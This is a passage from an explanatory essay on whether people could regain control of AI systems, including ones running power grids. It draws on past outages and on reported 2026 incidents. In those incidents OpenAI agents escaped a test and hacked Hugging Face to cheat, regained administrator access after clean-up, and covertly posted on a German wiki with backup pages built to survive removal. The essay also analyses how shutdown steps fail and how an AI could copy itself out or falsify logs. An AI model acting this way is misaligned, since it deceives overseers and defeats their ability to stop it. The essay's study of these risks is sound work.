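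Knight could have disconnected the system at any point. Its router handled only about 1 percent of American share trading, so customers could have gone elsewhere. The SEC found that staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect, and they tried to repair the system while it was still trading. Engineers facing a faulty AI in a control room might also try to repair it while it is running, especially if switching it off would interrupt service to customers.

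### One bad update on millions of computers

Knight's error stayed mostly within one company. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world, and computers running its software on Windows began to crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 percent of the total, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

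CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others crashed again every time they started up, so they couldn't download a repair. Technicians often had to fix them in person, one at a time. At 15 minutes per computer, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would take about 53,000 people a working week. Some machines recovered after repeated restarts, and most were running again within about a week. Airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand and hospitals went back to paper. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

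This is the clearest real example of correlated failure. The customers had little in common except a supplier, and none of them had done anything wrong that day. Organisations that used different security software carried on working. Like the results from the simulated nuclear control room, this supports the case for variety.

If many utilities used the same AI model over the internet, it could fail for all of them at once in a similar way. The repair might be much quicker, because the supplier could restore the previous version for every customer at once. But this would work only if the supplier still controlled the model and the utilities still had power and an internet connection.

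### Restarting a dead grid

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is the best recent test of whether people can restart a large grid. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from a 49-member official inquiry, found that voltage in Spain rose too high, which caused generators to disconnect. Those generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Spain lost about 2,000 megawatts of generation in three steps, starting at 12:32:57, and the whole system had lost power by 12:33:24.

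Operators had equipment that could lower the voltage, but they switched it by hand. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the equipment's capacity was connected, and they could not connect the rest in time. The automatic defences worked as designed but failed because they were built for a different kind of emergency. They cut off customers to stop the frequency from falling, which doesn't fix excessive voltage.

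Recovery took much longer than the collapse, and depended on people, neighbouring countries and preparation. According to a preliminary timeline from ENTSO-E (2025), power from France reached a Spanish line 11 minutes after the blackout, and a link from Morocco followed at 13:04. By about 13:30, several Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun a black start, which means starting without outside power. Portugal's two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Operators restored power in small areas around such plants and then joined those areas together. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that it had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00.

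pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* reports that the inquiry credited restoration procedures, fallback strategies and the commitment of everyone involved. The inquiry's head, Klaus Kaschnitz, called the recovery "quite rapid" but wanted operators to test black starts more often. The inquiry preferred a test every three years, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). Kaschnitz also wanted telecommunications guaranteed for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). Both proposals would strengthen manual fallback.

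The recovery took about 16 hours, which gives a real repair time for the earlier formula for the cost of disconnecting an AI. Suppose again that a day's electricity is worth 100. Losing all of it for 16 hours would cost about 67, though the actual cost was lower because supply came back gradually. The cheapest of the invented examples cost 60, so a government might well accept a loss of this size to get rid of a dangerous AI. But the Iberian operators still had their staff, their control systems and neighbours with power, and no one was trying to bring the grid down again.

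Operators also restarted the grid without a full explanation of the blackout, which they could do because the fault did not come back. Eleven months later, the panel still could not say why some generators had disconnected, because the owners had incomplete fault records or none. If an AI had caused the blackout and was still connected, operators would have needed to find that out before restarting the grid.

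### When attackers held the controls

On 23 December 2015, hackers briefly had more control over part of Ukraine's power grid than its operators did. They attacked three electricity distribution companies within half an hour of one another, opened the circuit breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme that studies attacks on industrial systems. The hackers may have begun preparing in May 2014.

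The attackers lost control within hours. The companies switched to manual mode, and crews went to substations and closed the breakers by hand. At one company, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours, according to SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing information on threats. Claims Journal's *Ukraine Power Grid Hack Was Sophisticated* (2016), citing a US investigation, reported that the companies were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later.

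The attack weakens the idea that whoever controls the software controls the grid. The hackers could open breakers, but they couldn't stop workers on site from closing them. They also only disrupted the supply and never tried to run it. But the recovery directly supports the warning about manual fallback. A company that had replaced its hand-operated switches and let its crews go couldn't have restored power until its computers were safe to use again.

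The hackers had partly prepared for the recovery. They damaged equipment that the companies used to control substations remotely and tied up a call centre with fake calls. But published accounts do not describe them responding to what the crews did. A more persistent attacker might have kept causing new faults as the crews repaired the old ones.

The amount of generation an attack takes offline is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Around the start of September 2026, saboteurs attacked a substation near Cologne and took 4,200 megawatts of generation offline, yet supply stayed stable, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). The loss was about twice the one that began the collapse in Spain, where voltage was already hard to control. A superintelligence that understood a grid at least as well as its operators could presumably attack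 when a small loss would do the most damage.

Human attackers have also begun using AI agents against energy companies. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, describes reports that attackers used AI agents to break into at least seven energy companies in July and steal data. It mentions no power outages. People chose the targets, so this was misuse of AI. The article also discusses attacks on small American water systems, but says there is no evidence that those involved AI.

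### AI agents that broke out of a test

In the same month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person wanted them to.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the episode began in May 2026, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant only to supply them with software. In one of the earliest notes, an agent asked for a missing file. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team had noticed instances of this. In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator access to the internal service. An alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service, causing it to fail. Staff took it offline the next day, withdrew the agents'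 credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents began getting out by a different route.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test of exploiting security flaws by finding the answers. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers, broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, and gained administrator-level control over parts of those systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its own network, and then began to contain the agents.

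The problem was fairly simple to contain once OpenAI understood it. OpenAI stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and cut the test environment's connections. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. To work out what had happened, Hugging Face ran another company's AI model on its own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 events.

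People lacked effective control of the agents for 12 days, from their escape on 8 July to their containment on 20 July. Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. The episode roughly fits RAND's definition, though it is debatable whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic. It doesn't meet IST's stricter definition, because OpenAI could stop the agents, which ran on its computers, as soon as it decided to. OpenAI lost some research time by stopping them. The company reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

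The agents never held infrastructure that the public needed, and they didn't resist recovery for long. But they came back after the clean-up in early July, and on 19 July a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Neither event shows that the agents were trying to outlast the people in charge, because access helped with the test anyway. But regaining access made the clean-up harder, much as deliberate resistance would have.

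The episode supports Karnofsky's assumption about coordination more than the trading experiments did. Without being asked, agents in separate runs shared what they found, sorted messages into categories and worked out how to settle conflicts between their actions. Two different models took part. But their goal was to pass a test, which is very different from cooperating to overthrow anyone.

The Hugging Face breach is also a small example of Christiano's argument that training keeps whatever scores well. OpenAI found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That behaviour was cheating, and there is no sign that the agents wanted influence for its own sake.

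OpenAI calls this an outlier caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It had also deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. A later test showed that the instructions and controls OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. The number of remaining failures would still depend on the starting rate. If one run in ten went wrong without these protections, a hundredfold reduction would leave a thousand failures in every million runs.

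The most worrying part for infrastructure is how long people took to act. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sightings of unauthorised internet access and containment on 20 July. Staff members saw different parts of the problem, and the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Knight's staff also had warnings they didn't use, even though their program was much simpler.

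### Messages on a German wiki

Other OpenAI agents went unnoticed for longer. Their timed research task allowed them to read the internet but not to write on it, yet they found a way to post on DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. tbreak (2026) dates their first attempt to 11 May and their first successful post to 24 May. Activity rose sharply in June, as they swapped answers and ways around their restrictions.

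Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report on the messages in early September. They counted about 18,000 posts by agents that said they were from OpenAI. Reuters, which saw the report first, reported more than 15,000 edits and said the researchers had found them in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. The researchers couldn't establish the agents' motives because they couldn't read the agents' private reasoning.

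It is unclear how people regained control, or whether they knew they had lost it. The agents used the site for about two months, and then the posts dropped off abruptly, possibly because OpenAI had discovered the agents or only because the task had ended. Some agents had made backup pages designed to survive a clean-up of the site, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. This looks more like preparing to resist attempts to regain control than anything in the published accounts of the Hugging Face case, although the pages protected only a set of notes.

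The agents did little harm and controlled nothing that anyone needed, but the case supports the concern that people may not notice when a system goes wrong. The messages were in readable language on a public website, yet it took outsiders to find them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though most of the finds are small and many are unconfirmed. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

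Governments also depend on companies to tell them about such incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that New York state assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and that it had acted in good faith. It also said that standards for disclosing misalignment incidents were overdue.

### Why people got control back

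The time people needed varied from minutes to months, and so did what they relied on.

| Case | Time to end or reverse the failure | What people relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | 13 minutes to the pause, 36 until most prices were near normal | A limit set in advance |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Staff who could disconnect the system |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Hours to restore power, over two months of restricted operation | Crews and hand-operated breakers |
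| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, about a week for most computers | Technicians and paper procedures |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 12 to 16 hours | Black-start plants, trained staff and neighbouring grids |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 12 days from escape to containment | Control of the computers running the agents |
| German wiki, 2026 | About two months | Unclear |

In most of these cases, people could still work without the failed system or switch it off with bearable disruption. This is evidence against the claim that automation already leaves people helpless. But according to the argument from dependence, people will lose the crews, technicians and restart plans that made these recoveries possible. A country's recovery in 2015 or 2025 therefore doesn't show that it could recover after ten years of letting AI do the work.

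People in these incidents also didn't face an adversary that kept adapting as they recovered. A faulty update or a voltage surge doesn't adapt to engineers' repairs. The hackers in Ukraine prepared some obstacles but apparently did nothing further, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers. A misaligned superintelligence that wanted to keep control of a grid would have a reason to watch the repairs and interfere with them.

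The number of recoveries isn't very reassuring either. Even if all seven cases were alike and had ended with people back in control, the risk of failure could still be quite high. If people failed to recover from one such incident in three, they would have about a 6 percent chance of recovering seven times in a row. These cases were also easier than taking back control from a superintelligent AI would be. In Ukraine, switching to manual mode put the breakers out of the hackers' reach, which is possible only where crews can still work them by hand.

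## Could a government switch the system off?

When people regained control in past incidents, the owners of the failed system usually wanted it stopped. A government might have to stop an AI whose owners refused to act, couldn't act, or didn't know anything was wrong. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a powerful AI runs on many computers at once, so unplugging one would not stop it, though President Trump has said of AI systems that we "always have something to stop them".

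No government appears to have tried this for real. The limited evidence comes from studies of the legal and technical options, and from exercises in which officials act out a crisis.

### Six ways to stop an escaped AI

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, published by Colgan and colleagues through Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, arranges the responses open to American companies and authorities in six escalating steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

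| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | Its developer, or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on computers the developer doesn't control |
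| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to cut it off | Internet carriers, exchange points and the data centre's landlord | Many companies must act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

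OpenAI needed only the first three steps to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no government had to force it to act. Officials would want to cut the power only if the earlier steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons those steps might fail. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the AI might be using the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that the AI was out of control.

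If each of the first five steps failed independently one time in five, all five would fail about once in 3,000 cases. But a capable AI could deliberately cause several steps to fail together, by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false monitoring data.

The study's main example is a moderately dangerous AI running on computers that people can identify. A medium-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the AI gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments that it passes off as consulting fees. It keeps creating new credentials, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. The original developer can't switch it off, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted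 model or the computers it runs on. The company sees nothing wrong, because the AI falsifies its logs.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderate danger for their example because the law matters most in such cases. If civilisation were threatened, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. The AI in the example is therefore much weaker than a superintelligence, and the public doesn't depend on it for anything. Switching off the data centre would hurt the other businesses that rent space there, but it wouldn't black out a city. Switching off an AI that ran a power grid would do much more harm.

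### Why cutting the power might not stop it

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the AI, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

An escaped AI would be hard to locate. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the AI could run at many sites that are smaller and less conspicuous than the one where it was trained.

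Data centres also have their own batteries and generators. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Large groups of data centres now sometimes leave the grid without anyone ordering them to. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that data centres in Northern Virginia suddenly cut their demand by 3.8 gigawatts on 22 July 2026, the largest such event in the history of the grid operator PJM. Savalia (2026) notes in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the standards body NERC had investigated a similar event in 2024.

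Earlier that month, the US Energy Department had told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators during a heatwave, so that residents would have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Federal officials can therefore sometimes get data centres off the grid at short notice. But the generators were there to keep the computers running, and officials dealing with a rogue AI would want to shut the computers down.

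Generators could also give an AI time to copy itself elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that its files take up 2 terabytes and the site can send out 10 gigabits a second. One copy would take about 27 minutes. If the generators had fuel for two days, the AI could send out more than 100 copies, one after another, before the site lost power. The copies would need suitable computers to run on, but officials would still do better to cut the network connections before the power. Cutting the connections is step 5 on the ladder, which requires many private companies to act together.

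Colgan and colleagues accept that switching off an AI probably won't work if it can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. They add that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device, but their analysis is about agents that can't.

Switching off many data centres at once could also harm the grid, because a sudden loss of demand raises voltage and frequency. In November, NERC and PJM sent federal regulators separate proposals for reliability requirements on large computing sites, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. PJM has been considering a rule that would make data centres stay connected through brief disturbances. The rule would help keep the grid stable, but it wouldn't help a government disconnect a data centre.

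An AI that already ran the grid would be even harder to disconnect from it, because an order to open a breaker might have to pass through the AI's own software. When hackers cut power in parts of Ukraine in 2015, crews restored it by operating breakers by hand. A crew could cut grid power to a data centre the same way, if the breaker could still be operated by hand and the crew knew which one to open.

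### What American law allows

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the US government decided it had to stop an escaped AI by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid make no provision for disconnecting an industrial site quickly. The people who wrote them did not consider that a computer acting by itself in one building might endanger people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved wouldn't act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go to court, and the AI might copy itself elsewhere before a judge issued an order.

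A president who believed that thousands of people were about to die might still order a utility to cut the power and defend the decision in court later. But someone at the utility would have to carry out the order, and the company's lawyers might advise waiting for a judge. The study also covers only the United States. A government that owned its national grid company might find it easier to get a line disconnected, though generators could still keep the system running.

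The legal obstacle is probably the easiest to remove, since a legislature could grant emergency authority without rebuilding any infrastructure. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

A bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require technology companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their AI systems. *AI models are escaping their cages*, by Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the congressmen who introduced the bill, also argues for rules on reporting incidents. A federal department would receive reports within seven days and have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in about two days, so a report on the seventh day would have come too late to prevent the break-in, although it might have helped officials prepare for the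 next incident.

*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece against the bill, describes the kind of scenario the bill is meant to address, in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A useful switch would have to work even then. But if one switch could stop every copy of a widely used model, a hacker, a hostile government or another AI that gained control of the switch could shut down every hospital and utility that relied on the model.

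Companies are working on their own switches. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI overhauled its response system, and it now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. An AI would monitor the reasoning of other AIs for signs of trouble. This could save a lot of time, since OpenAI's staff took 12 days to contain the agents after they escaped in July. But people would then rely on one AI to monitor another, and the switch would cover only computers that OpenAI controls.

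### If the AI has spread around the world

If a superintelligence had copied itself across the internet, officials could not stop it by disconnecting a single building. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and on a global scale. It examines nuclear explosions that damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue one. Vermeer has in mind an AI that nobody has built, one that could survive without human maintenance and is so dangerous that people would accept enormous damage to stop it.

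The most destructive of these options is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that induce a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. A pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, enough to ruin some small devices. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold. Large data centres may be well shielded this way, whereas long power lines are exposed and pick up more of the pulse. The attack might therefore destroy much of the public's electricity supply and leave many of the AI's computers intact.

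It would also take a lot of bombs. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would expose roughly 100,000 square kilometres to more than 75 percent of the maximum field strength. Covering the contiguous United States at that level would take about 50 to 100 detonations, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. Larger bombs wouldn't help much, because the field stops getting stronger above a certain bomb size. The attackers would also have to wait between detonations for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows how long.

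Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. Even if they held back, people would lose the computers, telephones and electricity they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could hold at once. There is also no practical way to find out how much damage the pulses would do without setting one off.

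Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but probably no more reliable. This would aim to stop the AI's copies from spreading and working together. One way would be to get the largest network companies to stop announcing routes for traffic, but the United States would need to control nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.

The domain name system, which turns web addresses into numbers, looks like an easier target. Twelve organisations operate the servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all twelve shut down their servers, many computers would keep working from stored copies for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. The internet would then be almost unusable for people, but a clever AI might be barely affected because it could use the numbers directly.

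Unplugging the physical network would be more thorough, but it has over 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic, and an AI might need much less capacity than people do.

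Any of these shutdowns would also disrupt payments, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of other infrastructure. A shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove its copies, and organise this without the internet.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, though still speculative. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The defenders would have one advantage, since they could give their AI whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power.

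The difficulty is keeping control of the defending AI. If its makers restrict what it can do, a less restricted opponent may beat it, but if they don't, they may have a second rogue AI. Even a built-in off switch could be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find it and use it. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, thinks such tools would be more useful for cleanup once people had contained the rogue AI by other means.

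The paper is a poor guide to whether people could stop a rogue AI that had spread less widely. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He also assumes governments have made no preparations. If they had agreed on a plan beforehand, many countries could take smaller, less harmful steps at the same time, and nobody would need to attempt a worldwide shutdown alone.

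### Officials in a simulated robot insurgency

A way to stop an AI doesn't help much if officials can't decide when to use it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on this problem, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, a group of 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

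In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, intelligence reports confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

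The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | What this meant for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China's help would be welcome |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Rapid cooperation would be essential |

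The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. If it wrongly blamed China for an AI's attack, it would waste time and could turn its most important potential partner into an enemy. A misaligned AI that understood this would have a good reason to make its attack look Chinese. Finding the real culprit can be slow even without such a trick. OpenAI took about a week to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents.

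Players found some measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups of players wanted to shut down infected machines, but they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. To decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the robots might be imported, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers as well as American ones. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case the attacker had taken over the software.

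The government also had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI, and most of the people who could do it worked for private companies. Players asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to China that would already be in place. One group realised that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone network, so the government would need another way to reach everyone whose help it wanted. The groups' ideas for counterattacks ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer found unpromising.

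The players also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the second turn.

That last judgement is weak evidence of what would happen. RAND wrote the scenario, in which the AI had already spread around the world before the players learned what it was, so the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is. Nobody tested whether any of the proposed responses would work. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and one group included just one person with government experience. Vermeer also co-wrote the report, so it isn't fully independent of his study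 of technical options. The list of missing capabilities is more useful, because people who would have to make these decisions, or who study them, found that they couldn't carry out their own plans.

### When the state has backed the AI

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three 2026 exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. This was a more familiar kind of crisis, misuse by people, but the officials still had to work out how to control a dangerous AI.

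FlowGPT's developer had public money and the government's backing. In principle, the government could withhold funding or contracts, but acting against the company meant damaging a strategic asset and admitting its own mistake. Officials also had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on what the company chose to tell them about the model's risks.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The leverage disappeared, because pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer keep such a model out of criminals' hands. A government would be in much the same position if an AI escaped and ran on computers that its developer didn't control.

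Officials in the European sessions also lost time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree beforehand on the thresholds for declaring one. National agencies couldn't decide what to protect first because they had no basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

These exercises have the same limits as RAND's American ones, since the organisers chose the crisis. But the two sets used different scenarios in four countries, and in both, officials lacked independent technical knowledge, a clear understanding of their own infrastructure and a plan. Both sets used RAND's format, which asks participants what they need to prepare, so the agreement between them is somewhat weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

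### Hardening infrastructure in advance

A more hopeful view is that governments could restore much of their leverage before a crisis by hardening infrastructure, making it difficult to attack and safe to shut down. Gruetzemacher argues that people can do this without outsmarting a superintelligence, by building systems around physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, autonomous machines could contain hardware that stops them from acting without cryptographic authorisation, and power stations could have rapid shutdown switches that only a person on site can operate. He draws on a security framework by Vermeer and a RAND colleague that would close off the easier attacks, forcing an AI to rely on riskier ones, such as persuading people, which might fail or attract attention.

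Gruetzemacher recommends different preparations for accidents and for hostile AI. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to follow, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges and in nuclear reactors. Companies could install them now without much political difficulty. If someone tampered with a circuit breaker, it would disconnect the AI.

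That default is sensible for a trading program but more awkward for an AI that runs a power grid. A saboteur could cause a blackout just by tampering with the breaker, unless people could run the grid by hand. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down infrastructure on a large scale, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

Officials would need to take deliberate steps against a hostile AI, first monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems, then shutting down networks, and finally shutting down power and industry. They would keep each step in place until they were confident they had dealt with the AI. This could take a long time, because the AI might have hidden dormant copies that would start up again when the restrictions ended. The surest remedy would be to replace the affected computers and network equipment, but Gruetzemacher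 doubts anyone would go that far unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

Hardening also includes preparing for the harm that a shutdown would cause. Stocks of food and medicine and spare power supplies would make officials less afraid to act and let them act on weaker evidence. Suppose p is the probability that an AI really has escaped, H the harm it would then do and C the harm that shutting it down would cause. A shutdown is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, that is, if p is above C/H. With the invented figures used earlier for disconnecting an AI, and H at 3,650 units, officials would have to be at least 38 percent sure if C were 1,400, but less than 2 percent would be enough if C were 60. Since identifying the attacker can take a week or more, these preparations could matter as much as a better switch.

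Gruetzemacher expects these preparations to deter a hostile AI too, because it would be less sure of winning. But he recognises that an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to a RAND paper on protecting infrastructure from a superintelligence, points out that fully effective defences would also stop a criminal, state or company from using an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Even freely downloadable models would then no longer threaten human survival.

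There are good reasons to doubt that hardening could achieve this much. Physical limits protect only equipment that engineers have designed, built and maintained correctly. A superintelligence might find flaws they missed, or persuade the person holding the key. OpenAI's agents, for example, found another way out within days of the clean-up in early July. Those agents were much less capable than a superintelligence, although the environment they escaped from wasn't built to hold one.

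Cost is another obstacle, and Pendleton and colleagues expect it to grow as companies build AI into critical systems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. Gruetzemacher thinks hardening critical systems would win political support more easily than slowing AI development. Manual switches and crews who have practised using them are also useful after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so a utility might pay for them even if its managers thought superintelligence would never arrive.
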